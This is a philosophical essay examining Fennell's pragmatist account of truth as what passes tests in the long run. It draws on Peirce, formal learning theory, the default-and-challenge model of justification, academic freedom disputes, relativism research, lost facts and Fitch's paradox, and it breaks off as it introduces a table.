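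In a note, Fennell concedes that passing the tests in the long run is an ideal, because nobody ever completes it. He says that this ideal plays no part in his account, since comparisons between actual beliefs supply the objectivity. But those comparisons show only that beliefs conflict, and truth differs from present justification in requiring that a belief would go on passing the tests without end. His account therefore still depends on the ideal. This standard is more modest than perfect conditions, since it involves only ordinary tests that people could carry out at any given time, and so it partly escapes the dilemma that Fennell raised for ideal justification. However, on Legg's reading, Peirce did not assume perfect conditions either, only a limit that inquiry approaches without reaching, so Fennell's James is closer to Peirce than Fennell thinks.

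### Being right in the limit

Formal learning theory, a mathematical study of how to draw conclusions from evidence, gives a precise account of how inquiry could reach the truth even if no belief is ever finally established. Putnam and Mark Gold independently developed its basic ideas in the 1960s, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly later extended them. In *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, Schulte (2005) names Peirce as a forerunner and attributes to James the remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer.

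The standard example is an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She observes one raven after another without end, and this infinite series of observations is called a data stream. We assume for now that if a raven of another colour exists, she will eventually see one. A method is a rule that determines her answer after each observation. It settles the question in the limit if, on every possible data stream, its answers are all correct after some point.

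The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a simple method for eventually settling on the correct answer to whether all ravens are black. An ornithologist says "All ravens are black" until she sees one that isn't, and from then on says "Not all ravens are black". If all ravens are black, she is right from the start. If not, she is right from the moment she sees an exception. Whatever the data stream, she ends up with the correct answer and changes her mind at most once.

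An ornithologist who generalises that all ravens are black can never establish this with certainty, whatever method she uses. Suppose a method declared the generalisation certain after a thousand black ravens. It would make the same declaration even if the next raven were going to be white, and it would then be wrong. An ornithologist who refused to answer until she was certain would do worse than the one who generalises, because if all ravens were black she would never answer. Someone can therefore reach the truth and keep it permanently without ever being able to prove it, as the long-run account requires.

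Some questions have no method that settles them even in this sense. Suppose that the observations are 0s and 1s, in any order, and that the question is whether 1 occurs infinitely often. No method gets this right in the limit on every sequence:

1. Suppose that some method does.
2. Show it nothing but 0s. At some point it must answer "no", because if the 0s went on for ever, 1 would never occur and "no" would be correct.
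3. When it answers "no", show it a single 1 and then more 0s. It must answer "no" again at some later point, because if these 0s went on for ever, 1 would have occurred only once.
4. Keep doing this. Each time the method answers "no" after a new 1, show it another 1 and then more 0s.
5. The resulting sequence contains infinitely many 1s, so the correct answer is "yes". But the method answers "no" infinitely often, so it never settles on "yes".
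6. This contradicts step 1.

The question becomes easy if we already know that the sequence eventually becomes all 0s or all 1s. We can then answer "yes" after each 1 and "no" after each 0. We may change our minds many times, but we will eventually settle on the correct answer.

The same reasoning applies to the long-run definition of truth. Suppose we test a belief once a year and record whether it passes or fails. By this definition, the belief is true if and only if it fails only finitely many times. So if every record is possible, no method can settle in the limit which beliefs are true in this sense. If we assume that every record eventually becomes all passes or all failures, we can settle the question in the limit by going by the latest result. Peirce hoped that inquiry would converge in this way, but James, on Jackman's reading, doubted it. Without the assumption of convergence, Fennell's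 truths may be out of reach even for people who inquire for ever.

### Errors that nobody ever corrects

On the long-run account, a belief that passes every test for ever cannot be false, but a realist thinks it can. Suppose the figure in the window is a man waiting for a friend. The passer-by watches for a minute, decides the figure is a mannequin and walks on. The man leaves soon afterwards, nobody else notices him, and the passer-by never has any reason to change his mind. If only actual tests count, the passer-by's belief is true and there was a mannequin in the window, which is absurd. If the definition also covers what further tests would have shown, his belief is false, because he would have seen the man leave if he had stayed. This gives Fennell another reason to accept the "would" in the definition.

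This account requires a true belief to go on passing the tests, so holding a belief stubbornly is also not enough to make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of incompetent people who remain unaware of their incompetence. They can believe they are competent for a lifetime, but only because they do not examine that belief properly.

Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, presents a more difficult case. Lin drops the assumption that the ornithologist will sooner or later see a nonblack raven if there is one, and imagines a demon who always hides a white raven behind her. She sees only black ravens, just as she would if all ravens were black, so any method gives the same answers in both situations. If a method settles on the correct answer in one, it must fail to do so in the other, so no method settles the question in every possible situation.

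The long-run account has trouble here because the three tests also give the same results in both situations. "All ravens are black" fits her experience, is consistent with her other beliefs and disturbs none of them, and this will never change. The definition therefore makes it true in both situations, but it is false in the one where there is a white raven.

Fennell might say that somebody else would see the raven, but we can suppose that the demon hides it from everyone. He might also say that nobody has a real doubt, one with a specific reason behind it, about hidden ravens. That may be a good reason not to worry about them, but it doesn't make the belief true when there is a hidden raven. His remaining option is to call a raven nobody could ever detect a "metaphysical fairytale", as a verificationist would. This is harder to accept about a white raven than about Descartes's deceiver,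 because a white raven is an ordinary visible object, and everyone understands what it would be for one to be behind her.

It seems best to say that the ornithologist would be wrong forever. If so, the long-run account only partly fits the first intuition, that no amount of justification makes a belief true, because it fits only for finite amounts. That is enough for fallibilism about our present beliefs, but it is less than realists want.

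A realist who admits that such errors are possible can still have a reason to generalise from black ravens. Lin compares nine standards for how well a method can converge to the truth, and proves that only methods that generalise meet the highest standard achievable in this problem. That standard requires a method to be right in almost all situations, in a technical sense, whichever answer is correct. Someone who always answered "Not all ravens are black" would be right whenever there was a white raven, hidden or not, but would fail the standard because they would never be right if all ravens were black. The generalising ornithologist meets it, because she fails only when every exception stays hidden for ever. Lin's argument assumes that these are good standards for judging a method, but it does not define truth in terms of justification.

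### Who fixes the right answer?

Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* describes guaranteed convergence in the limit as a precise version of a "fallibilist, Peircean vision" of success in inquiry. The mathematics takes the correct answer as given, so it doesn't clearly support the long-run account of truth. Schulte explains that whoever sets up a problem in learning theory must specify which hypothesis is correct for each complete data stream, and the method has no influence on this. The theory is "agnostic about what correctness is", so the correct hypothesis could be the true one, the simplest true one, or just one that fits all the observations.

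If we defined the correct answer as whatever a method settles on, an inquirer who always said "Not all ravens are black", whatever she saw, would be correct by definition, and so would anyone else who stopped changing her mind. Converging to the truth would no longer be an achievement. Fennell's definition is not as empty as this, because a belief has to pass tests that include experience, which the inquirer doesn't control. But it does make it trivial that a belief which passes the tests for ever is true. A correspondence theorist can say something more informative, that the ornithologist's method reaches the truth because the colours of the ravens determine what she sees. The correspondence theorist can also accept every theorem of learning theory. So learning theory supports Fennell's view that we can reach the truth without certainty, but not his view of what truth is.

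The long-run account faces a long-standing objection to convergence in the limit, that it is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. Changing the first thousand entries in a belief's record from passes to failures, or the reverse, would not affect whether the belief is true by the definition. Passing the tests today is therefore, by itself, no evidence of whether a belief is true. To respect the second intuition, that better justification makes truth more likely, Fennell needs passing today to be a sign of passing in future, and a sceptic about induction will ask for a reason to think it is.

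Learning theorists have a partial answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose an inquirer has seen only black ravens but says that not all ravens are black. If she keeps seeing black ones, she must eventually change her mind, or she will never be right if all ravens are black. But she may then see a white raven and have to change it back. An inquirer who generalises from the start changes her mind at most once. This gives someone who wants to reach the truth with as few reversals as possible a reason to generalise, but it is not evidence that the next raven will be black. Fennell therefore has to rely on induction to connect present justification with truth, much as a correspondence theorist does.

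## Real doubt, and when a settled belief must be defended

On the long-run account, any belief that passes the three tests today could fail them later. Fennell borrows Peirce's distinction between real doubt, which a specific reason prompts, and the bare possibility of error. Only real doubt counts against a settled belief, so the possibility of later failure is not a reason to doubt everything now.

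### Doubt needs a reason

Peirce drew the distinction in 1868, in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities*. Descartes had proposed to begin philosophy by doubting everything he could, and Peirce replied that nobody can begin this way. We have to begin with the beliefs we have, and it does not occur to us that many of them can be questioned. A rule telling us to doubt them does not produce doubt. Peirce thought Descartes's followers would never be satisfied until they had recovered every belief they had pretended to give up, and he compared this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. A person may come to doubt something he used to believe, but then he has "a positive reason for it".

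This is partly a claim about psychology. In 1905 Peirce asked whether you would call it doubting to write on a piece of paper that you doubt. But Fennell needs a claim about reasons, and feelings of doubt do not always match the reasons for it. A man who has just locked his front door and tried the handle may still feel real anxiety about whether he locked it. Peirce also allowed that someone may fail to feel a doubt they should feel. If able and fair-minded people examine a theory and reject it, he wrote, this "ought to create doubts in the mind of the author".

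In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce described how a doubt leads to an inquiry. A belief is a habit that guides what we do. Doubt disturbs the habit and is unpleasant, so we struggle to get rid of it, and this struggle is what he called inquiry. For example:

1. A woman believes that her train leaves at ten past nine, and she plans her morning around it.
2. A neighbour mentions that the railway changed its timetable on Monday. She now has a specific reason for doubt and is unsure when to leave.
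3. The reason suggests what she should check, which is the new timetable.
4. If her train still leaves at ten past nine, she keeps her belief. If it leaves at nine, she changes her belief and her plans.
5. In either case she stops inquiring, although the new timetable could contain a misprint.

If the neighbour had said only that anyone can be wrong about a train, the woman would have had nothing to check. Fennell makes the same point about the figure in the shop window. The passer-by can investigate whether he really saw it move, but not the bare possibility that he is wrong. If the woman was 98% confident about her train, the news about the timetable should make her less confident. The remark that she might be wrong should not, because she had already allowed for that in the other 2%.

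Sensible people sometimes check without a specific reason. Surgical teams count their swabs before closing a wound, even when nobody suspects one is missing. Peirce could say that they have a positive reason, since other teams have left swabs inside patients. But if a general record of mistakes is enough, his rule excludes very little, because people have made mistakes in almost every subject. Peirce may have seen that inquiry does not always need a felt doubt. Hildebrand argues that Peirce, in his articles of the late 1870s, had already begun to move away from genuine doubt as the necessary starting point of philosophical inquiry.

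### Default and challenge

Fennell mentions a modern version of Peirce's idea, the default-and-challenge model of justification, which he takes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On this model, some beliefs are justified because there are normally no reasons against them, whereas on a more traditional view, a belief is justified only if the believer has reasons that support it. A man who looks across a field and says "There's a barn" is entitled to his belief by default, without first showing that his eyes are working. He has to defend it only if someone properly challenges it.

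In a standard example from epistemology, people in a certain district have put up barn façades, which look just like barns from the road but have nothing behind them. Fennell says we do not have to rule out a façade unless we have some positive evidence that we are in such a district. But whether a driver has this evidence is a separate matter from whether there are façades.

| Are there façades in the district? | Has the driver heard that there are? | Must he check before believing he sees a barn? | Could he easily be wrong if he does not check? |
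|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes, from a false rumour | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under this model, a driver who has heard a false rumour about barn façades has to check whether he is looking at a real barn, although he is in no danger of being wrong. A driver who is surrounded by façades but has heard nothing does not have to check, yet many philosophers would say he does not know he is looking at a barn, even if he happens to be looking at the only real one for miles. So the model is a good account of when someone believes responsibly, but a responsible belief can still be very likely to be false.

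Peirce gave a medical example of the same thing in his 1868 paper. A doctor bled a man who was close to death from cholera, and by the next morning the man was well enough to be about. Peirce thought that someone who knew only this could fairly infer that bleeding tends to cure cholera. But suppose that recoveries from cholera are often sudden, and that the doctor knew of a hundred other trials whose results he had not reported. Anyone who learned this would see that the inference was worthless. A reader of the doctor's report lacks a reason for doubt only because the doctor withheld it.

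### Does this answer the sceptic?

Fennell uses Peirce's distinction to argue that we need not doubt that there is a table in front of us, because we have no positive reason to think that Descartes's deceiver exists. A sceptic can reply that she never claimed to have such a reason, or to feel any doubt herself. She wants to know why our experience makes it likely that there is a table. Telling her that nobody has given us a reason to doubt it does not answer her question, just as a lack of proof may be enough to acquit a defendant but does not show that he is innocent.

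A pragmatist can object to the sceptic's assumption that a belief has no justification until someone supplies a reason for it, and that this reason needs a further reason, and so on. Nobody could meet that demand, and the default-and-challenge model doesn't impose it. The model also requires challengers to rely on beliefs of their own. The neighbour who warns a driver about façades trusts her memory and whoever told her about them. So we can challenge any belief, but not all of them at once.

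This is a good reply to someone who just keeps asking "How do you know?", but it is less effective against a sceptic who argues from things we already believe. She can point out that seeming to see a table is no evidence against a deceiver who fakes one, just as a good reference is no evidence of ability if the employer praises everyone. This is a specific argument, so it needs an answer. The best answer is probably that we were entitled to think the deceiver very unlikely to begin with. Peirce's view that we must start from the beliefs we have explains why this is permissible, but not why beliefs held this way should tend to be true.

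When nobody has found a reason against an ordinary belief, that is evidence for it. Suppose you start with even odds on some belief. If it is false, there is a 90% chance that someone would have found a reason against it by now, and if it is true, nobody would have. Learning that nobody has found one should raise your confidence from 50% to about 91%. But a perfect deceiver who made you see a table that wasn't there would leave no evidence of himself. The chance of finding a reason to doubt the table would then be zero, so the fact that nobody has found one should not change your confidence that it exists.

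I think Fennell therefore declines to answer the radical sceptic, though on respectable grounds. Peirce went further in the same 1868 paper, denying that we have any conception of something absolutely unknowable, which would exclude a deceiver whom nobody could ever detect. *The Importance of Being Earnest* argues that Peirce's fallibilism keeps scepticism in check only by taking on metaphysical commitments that apparently no other fallibilist is now inclined to accept. Fennell adopts Peirce's point about doubt without the metaphysics, so it gives him less protection against scepticism.

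### Academic freedom

Fennell applies his account to disputes about academic freedom in American universities. He distinguishes academic freedom from freedom of speech, which is an individual's right to express opinions, true or false, as long as this does not harm others. Academic freedom exists so that scholars can pursue the truth without interference. It belongs to the members of a discipline, who can limit it when a claim is false by the standards of their subject. A geography department that refuses to let someone teach that the earth is flat does not violate that person's freedom of speech.

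He argues that relativism about truth leads people to suppress their opponents' views:

1. For a relativist, groups that think different things have different truths, and no objective truth decides between them.
2. So a group needs no further justification for its view than that it is "our truth".
3. Since argument cannot settle which view prevails, power does, and the group in power suppresses the others.

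Fennell's main example from the right is the overhaul of New College of Florida by the state's governor, Ron DeSantis. By Fennell's account, DeSantis appointed six conservative trustees, and a conservative ally replaced the college's progressive president. The college closed its diversity office, refused tenure to five professors with progressive research interests, and dropped courses with certain content on race and gender. Fennell also cites three cases from the left. In 2021, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew a lecture invitation from Dorian Abbot, a geophysicist who had criticised some diversity and affirmative action programmes. The biologist Carole Hooven resigned from Harvard after students campaigned against her for saying that sex is binary. A 2020 letter from Princeton faculty proposed a committee to oversee the investigation and discipline of racist behaviour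 and research. Fennell thinks that many of the beliefs behind the progressive cases are true, but he objects to their supporters' attempts to protect them by silencing critics.

These are examples of people restricting views they oppose, but they are not clearly examples of relativism. Fennell says that DeSantis justified his measures by "his truth". But a governor who accuses a college of indoctrinating its students presumably thinks that what it teaches is wrong, and not just wrong for conservatives. Students who call a biologist's view false and harmful are not speaking as relativists either. People certain that they have the one objective truth have at least as much motive to silence others. Step 3 also does not follow from step 2, because a relativist could just as well conclude that no group should impose its truth on another. The Philosopher, a magazine, notes that both supporters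 and opponents of relativism have identified it with liberal politics, although conservatives have recently championed it too.

Fennell's positive proposal does not depend on this diagnosis. He is answering a worry he attributes to Michael Bérubé and Jennifer Ruth's book *It's Not Free Speech*. If any belief could be false, scholars might seem obliged to keep debating views they rejected long ago, and conservatives could exploit this. Fennell replies that the possibility of error is not enough to reopen a question. Someone who wants a new hearing for a discredited view must offer a new reason, such as a different argument for it or an objection to the argument that discredited it. For example, he says nobody has to take seriously the claim that systemic racism is a left-wing invention until its supporters produce concrete evidence, such as social and economic data that others can check.

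The rule is reasonable for a journal editor or a conference organiser, who has limited space and can read a summary before deciding. It is harder to apply to a public lecture, because the audience may not find out whether the speaker has a new reason until they have heard him. The rule also applies to views, not people, so it is no reason to cancel a geophysicist's lecture on geophysics because he holds a discredited view about university admissions.

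Teaching is a harder case, because each year's students are hearing the arguments for the first time. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people who never hear their opinions contested end up holding them as prejudices, without understanding the grounds for them. A lecturer may therefore have good reason to present the best case for a rejected view even when it contains nothing new. Fennell can allow this, since he says only that nobody is obliged to give the view another hearing. But he also defends keeping some views off the platform when there is no new reason to hear them. His argument supports the claim that nobody is obliged to invite a speaker, but not the stronger claim that there are good grounds to stop a colleague from inviting one.

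### Who decides what counts as a reason?

In a note, Fennell concedes that people will disagree about whether a challenger has a concrete reason, and that whoever is in power will probably settle the matter. He compares present-day disputes to the one between Cardinal Bellarmine and the followers of Copernicus. He answers that if inquiry stays open, it will help correct such mistakes in the long run.

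This concession is more damaging than he suggests. The default-and-challenge model can protect any established view, including Bellarmine's. Paul Boghossian uses a similar principle against relativists. Kusch reports in *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science* (2020) that Boghossian thinks we need to defend our standards of evidence against an alternative only if it is impressive enough to make us legitimately doubt our own. Bellarmine could have used this principle against the Copernicans, and by his standards the telescope did not give him a legitimate doubt. If each side decides for itself which doubts are legitimate, the principle favours whichever side already controls the universities.

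People in power can also prevent reasons for doubt from appearing. In a draft from 1872, Peirce imagined a state that settled opinion by force. Its officials would constantly repeat the official doctrines, teach them to the young, and stop anyone from expressing contrary ones. They would keep people ignorant, "lest they should learn of some reason to think otherwise". Hardly anyone there would have a real doubt about the doctrines, so on a simple reading of Fennell's rule they would never need defending.

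Peirce's own account of inquiry makes this awkward. He held that the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion, and wrote in another draft that when doubt ceases, "no matter how", reasoning has reached its end. By that standard, censorship that ends doubt is as good as evidence. Peirce objected that censorship would not work for ever. In *The Fixation of Belief* he argued that some people will notice that other countries and ages have believed different things, and will realise that they hold their own opinions only because of where they grew up. But this is a prediction about people, and a sufficiently thorough government might prove it wrong.

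The better objection to censorship is that it makes the absence of challenges to a belief almost no evidence that the belief is true. In the earlier example, nobody had found a reason against a belief, and this raised your confidence from 50% to 91% because people would probably have found one if the belief were false. Suppose censorship reduces the chance that they would find and publish a reason, if the belief were false, from 90% to 1%. The absence of challenges should then raise your confidence only to about 50.3%.

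Fennell could therefore restrict his rule so that a belief stands by default only where people have been free to look for reasons against it and to publish what they find. This would deny default status to the doctrines of Peirce's imaginary state. It would also give fallibilists a stronger argument for academic freedom than Fennell's own, since scholars who silence critics weaken the evidence for their own views. The problem of power would remain, because someone still has to judge whether inquiry has been free enough. Leaving that decision to a discipline, as Fennell's definition of academic freedom does, offers some protection against a governor but none against the discipline's own majority. Fennell appeals to the long run, but although inquiry may eventually correct the majority's mistake, it can do so only if the majority has not shut it down, and the correction would come too late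 for the people they dismissed.

### Relativism and "post-truth" politics

Commentators use "post-truth" to describe politics in which facts matter less than loyalty or feeling. Fennell says that some of them use it to mean, at least in part, a relativism in which anything goes. Many people think relativism fuels this kind of politics, and some critics also blame pragmatists, especially James and Rorty.

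Martin Kusch, a philosopher who defends relativism, thinks that the charge applies only to a crude version of it. He mainly discusses relativism about justification. Its defensible forms hold that we can rank standards of evidence only by relying on standards of our own. "Vulgar" relativists add that nobody can legitimately assess other people's standards, or that all standards are equally valid. According to Kusch, defensible relativists deny that any scientific result is absolutely true or justified, but they also reject "anything goes", and they can criticise other people's standards and learn from them. Fennell's argument depends on the vulgar version, because power has to decide only if nobody can assess anyone else's view.

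Boghossian doubts that a relativist can avoid the vulgar version. Suppose a relativist meets Otto, who believes in ghosts because he has read about them in fairy tales. By her scientific standards, Otto is mistaken. As a relativist, she also thinks that his belief is justified by his own standards and that he is not at fault. Kusch describes a possible reply, that she is speaking first as someone committed to science and then as a theorist of standards. Boghossian thinks that anyone who takes both perspectives regards the same belief as both faulty and faultless. The objection has some force, but a relativist who holds both views of Otto's belief can still show him the evidence against ghosts, and her relativism gives her no reason to silence him. Kusch's defence seems to answer Fennell's claim if that claim is about what relativism implies, but it leaves open how relativism affects people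 who hold it less carefully than Kusch does.

Philosophers have recently debated whether pragmatists bear some responsibility for post-truth politics. In *Pragmatist Truth in the Post-Truth Age* (2021), Pihlström thinks pragmatists should worry that James's remark that truth is the expedient in our way of thinking could lead down a slippery slope to populist politics, though he also finds resources in pragmatism for resisting this. Wójtowicz (2025), replying to Dariusz Juruś, concludes from James's definition of truth and related ideas that James's pragmatism is not a source of post-truth. Forstenzer argues that Rorty did not cause post-truth politics but bears some intellectual responsibility for it, because he was complacent about the danger of stressing in public debate how contingent our ways of justifying beliefs are.

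Close reading can show whether James or Rorty held the views that critics attribute to them, but showing that those views influenced politics would require evidence that politicians or voters got their ideas about truth from pragmatists, directly or indirectly. There may also be no post-truth era to explain. Hannon, in *The Politics of Post-Truth*, argues that people who use the label treat those they disagree with as if they had stopped caring about truth. Someone who believes that the government is hiding the truth about vaccines thinks there is a truth to hide. *The task of critique in times of post-truth politics* argues that post-truth discourse combines doubts about truth in general with a firm belief in particular "facts", notably that conspiracies are behind everything.

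Psychologists have looked for a connection between people's views about truth and the false claims they accept. Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, surveyed three representative samples of American adults. They used the first (510 people) to develop their questions, asked the second (630) about conspiracy theories, and asked the third (initially 965) about issues such as climate change and whether vaccines cause autism. People who thought that truth is political were more likely to accept falsehoods about these issues. However, the questions do not clearly measure relativism. One asked whether people agreed that "Facts are dictated by those in power". A realist who thinks that the powerful lie could agree with that, and Fennell comes close to saying the same when he says that power will probably settle what counts as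 a reason.

Julia Aspernäs and two colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden asked more directly about relativism. They distinguished subjectivists, who think that what a person feels to be true is true, from cultural relativists, who think that truth depends on one's culture or group. *Truth Relativism and its Ties to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, a Neuroscience News article that reprints the study's abstract, gives samples of 1,005 people in Sweden and 417 in Britain. In both countries, subjectivists were more inclined to believe conspiracy theories and to find deep meaning in nonsense sentences. In Britain, this held after the researchers allowed for analytical thinking, ideology and other factors. Cultural relativism's separate association with these beliefs was negative in Sweden and not statistically significant in Britain. This matters for Fennell because his argument is mostly about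 groups that each have their own truth, which is closer to cultural relativism than to subjectivism.

Aspernäs, Nilsson and Erlandsson (2025) later found, in *The role of truth relativist and realist views in bullshit receptivity*, that subjectivists were also more likely to share false scientific claims and less likely to share accurate ones. Believers in objective truth were less likely to share false claims. The researchers tried to test whether views about truth cause these differences by changing people's views, but the attempt was largely unsuccessful. The correlations therefore do not show that relativism makes people believe or spread falsehoods.

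The influence may partly run the other way. *The Challenge of Debunking Health Misinformation in Dynamic Social Media Conversations* describes an experiment conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers randomly assigned about 470 people to read different versions of an online exchange about wearing masks, then measured how far they thought there was an objectively true answer.

| What participants read | Average belief in an objective truth |
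|---|---|
| A false claim | 5.91 |
| A false claim and a correction | 6.18 |
| A false claim, a correction, and a reply that repeated the falsehood and rebuked the experts | 4.96 |
| All of these and a second correction | 5.31 |

The reply attacking the experts considerably lowered people's belief in an objective truth, and the second correction did not reliably restore it. The experiment covered one topic and measured only an immediate effect. But it suggests that some people come to doubt objective truth from watching others fight over the facts, without any philosophical argument.

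None of these researchers tested whether relativists are more willing to silence their opponents. The nearest result comes from the British survey, in which subjectivists tended to be more dogmatic (Linköping University, 2023). This surprised the researchers, and it fits Fennell's suspicion that talk of "my truth" can go with intolerance of other people's. But being dogmatic is different from suppressing a lecture, and the survey could not show that subjectivism caused the dogmatism. Biased reasoning is a simpler explanation of why both left and right protect their own views. In Aspernäs's doctoral research, with about 2,500 participants in Sweden and Britain, people on both sides became slightly worse at judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises when the topic was one of their own core issues (Linköping University, 2025). People can have that bias whatever they think truth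 is. Fennell's claim that relativism leads to suppression therefore rests on his examples, which would be just as easy to explain if everyone involved were a realist.

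## Truths that inquiry would never reach

Censors can hide a truth that open inquiry would have uncovered. A harder problem for Fennell is that there may be truths no inquiry would uncover, however open it was. Any such truth would be a counterexample to the convergence principle, which Klemick, in *Of Hopes and Hinges*, states roughly as follows:

- If a hypothesis is true, then people would believe it if they inquired into it for long enough and well enough.

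The converse of the convergence principle is that a hypothesis is true if people would believe it after such inquiry. Anyone who identifies truth with what inquiry would settle on needs this converse, because otherwise an ideal theory could be false. They also need the principle itself. Otherwise some statements would be true for a reason unrelated to inquiry, and it would be natural to think that all other true statements are true for the same sort of reason. Fennell's long-run definition implies the principle, because people who kept inquiring would come to hold any belief that is true by that definition.

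The principle also offers a possible answer to the radical sceptic, who suggests that the truth about the world might escape us however long we investigated. According to the principle, there is no such truth. *Truth and Reality* describes Peirce's further motive of clarifying the idea that reality is independent of what anyone thinks. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he allowed that people might accept a false proposition for as long as the human race lasted. But he held that if another species then arose with the ability and inclination to investigate, it would still arrive at the true one. Reality is therefore independent of what any finite number of people think, but not of what inquiry would finally lead to.

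### Lost facts

Peirce raised an objection to this himself. He asked what he should say about the minute facts of history that everyone has forgotten, the lost books of the ancients and "the buried secrets". These are lost facts, meaning past facts whose evidence has vanished. Misak's example is how many times Winston Churchill sneezed in 1945. Legg lists others from Peirce's critics, including the number of cakes on a tray at a party years ago and the number of dinosaurs that ever lived. The objection runs as follows:

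1. Churchill sneezed some definite number of times in 1945. Suppose it was 212.
2. Nobody counted, and nothing remains from which anyone could work out the total.
3. So however long and well people inquired, they would not come to believe that he sneezed 212 times.
4. By the convergence principle, it is not true that he sneezed 212 times.
5. But he did.

Peirce replied in 1878 by questioning step 3. He thought it "unphilosophical to suppose" that investigation would fail to answer any clear question if people carried it far enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of, and he asked who could say what people would know if science continued for a million or a billion years. He later recounted how the French philosopher Auguste Comte gave the chemistry of the stars as an example of something science could never discover, shortly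 before the invention of the spectroscope.

The example of the stars is less helpful than it looks, because their light was still arriving and astronomers needed only an instrument to analyse it, whereas in Churchill's case the evidence itself seems to have gone. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said of a similar example that he knew enough science to be sure nobody could ever settle it. He may have been too confident, since every sneeze perhaps leaves a tiny physical trace that a sufficiently advanced science could read. But then whether there is a truth about Churchill's sneezes would depend on how long such traces last, which seems unrelated to how often he sneezed.

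Klemick adds that Peirce misplaces the burden of proof. To defend the principle, Peirce has to give us reason to believe that inquiry would recover every lost fact, and it is not enough that we cannot rule out an answer to any particular question. Recovering every lost fact is much less likely than recovering any given one. If there were only a hundred lost facts, each with an independent 99% chance of recovery, the chance of recovering them all would be about 37%. With a few thousand, it would be practically zero.

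Lost facts also threaten bivalence, the rule that every statement is true or false. If inquiry would never settle whether Churchill sneezed an even number of times in 1945, then by the convergence principle neither answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics accuse pragmatists of denying bivalence for this sort of reason. Peirce was willing to give up the general rule. In 1905 he wrote that if opinion on a question would never stop swinging back and forth, even in the most favourable circumstances, the question has no true answer. According to Klemick, he thought we may assume that a question has a true answer only when we are investigating it, and that we are not justified in extending this assumption to every question.

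It is plausible that some questions have no true answer, such as whether a man with thinning hair is bald. But Churchill's sneezes in 1945 would have been easy to count, and every whole number is odd or even. Inquirers would presumably agree that his total was one or the other, so that claim is true on Peirce's account, but it might be neither true that the total was odd nor true that it was even. A more cautious pragmatist can say only that she has no guarantee of a true answer, since she does not know what inquiry would find. Most people think they do have a guarantee, because Churchill lived through the whole year and must have sneezed some number of times.

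A pragmatist can't dismiss the question as meaningless either. Mark Johnston, another critic of Peirce, imagined "Enigmas", things we could not possibly detect, and Legg replies that the hypothesis that they exist is meaningless because it gives us nothing to expect. That reply does not apply to a sneeze, which anyone in the same room can detect.

### The conditional fallacy

Putnam's earlier theory offers a better response, since it made truth depend on what a well-placed observer would believe, whether or not there was one. A secretary who followed Churchill through 1945 counting his sneezes would have known the total, so the theory allows for truths about many lost facts. But her presence could have changed the total. Suppose Churchill sneezed 212 times without her, but she would have given him a cold. She would then have correctly counted 240 sneezes, and the theory would give the wrong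 total for the actual year.

Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by explaining a fact in terms of what would happen under certain conditions, without noticing that those conditions could change the fact. If we said that a man is asleep if and only if he would say so when asked, we would overlook that the question might wake him.

Some statements can be true only if nobody investigates them. Let q be the statement that a certain pebble on the seabed weighs more than ten grams. "Nobody ever investigates q" may well be true. But if truth is what people would believe once they had investigated every question, this statement would be false, because by then they would have investigated q and would know that they had. A defender of the convergence principle can answer that people need only inquire into the statement itself, and that they might learn,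 without weighing the pebble, that nobody ever investigates q. But this answer does not help with "Nobody ever investigates anything about this pebble", because inquiring into that statement is investigating something about the pebble, which makes the statement false.

Alvin Plantinga used the same weakness in 1982 to argue that accounts like Peirce's have an absurd consequence. Wright gives a general version of the argument. It begins from the account that, necessarily, a statement is true if and only if people would believe it under ideal conditions, and applies this to the statement "Conditions are ideal":

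1. Suppose there could be a situation in which conditions are ideal but people do not believe that they are.
2. "Conditions are ideal" is true in that situation. So, by the account, people would believe it if conditions were ideal.
3. Conditions are ideal there, so people do believe it, which contradicts step 1.
4. So there could be no such situation. Necessarily, if conditions are ideal, people believe that they are.
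5. It follows that if conditions were ideal now, people would believe that they were.
6. By the account, whatever people would believe under ideal conditions is true.
7. So conditions are ideal now.

Nobody who holds the account believes this, since ideal conditions are supposed to be better than our own. A coherence theorist who defines truth by an ideally coherent system of beliefs faces the same argument and would have to conclude that somebody already has such a system.

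A pragmatist could block the argument by rejecting step 6, which uses the converse of the convergence principle, and keeping only the principle itself. Wright thinks this would be hard for a pragmatist to justify, because it allows an ideal theory to be false. It also leaves the problem of the pebble unsolved.

Another response is to let the ideal conditions vary from statement to statement, as Putnam does. The argument then works only if the conditions that are good for judging some statement are also good for judging whether those conditions hold. Wright asks whether we can be sure that this never happens, using Putnam's example of a chair in a study. A clear-headed man in the study with the lights on is well placed to judge whether it contains a chair. He also seems well placed to judge whether he is in the study with the lights on, though perhaps not whether someone has hypnotised him.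 If the two sets of conditions were exactly the same, the argument would prove that somebody is in the study now, even if the house is empty.

A pragmatist could also give up bivalence here. Putnam pointed out in 1990 that if inquirers verified that nobody would ever verify or falsify a certain statement, they could not then decide that statement. Wright replies that this shows that some truth lies beyond inquiry only if we assume that the statement is true or false anyway, which a follower of Peirce need not do. The reply is reasonable for questions in quantum mechanics, where answering one question may rule out answering another and it is debatable whether both have answers. It is less convincing for the pebble, because there are far more pebbles than people will ever ask about, so it is hard to deny that some pebble goes uninvestigated.

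### Fitch's paradox

If good enough inquiry is possible and would lead people to believe a truth, it seems they could come to know it. So anyone who accepts the convergence principle is likely to accept that every truth can be known. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof which implies that if every truth can be known, then every truth is known by somebody at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) recounts that Fitch learned of the argument in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who turned out to be the logician Alonzo Church.

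In the table, p is any statement, and K(p) means that somebody at some time knows that p.

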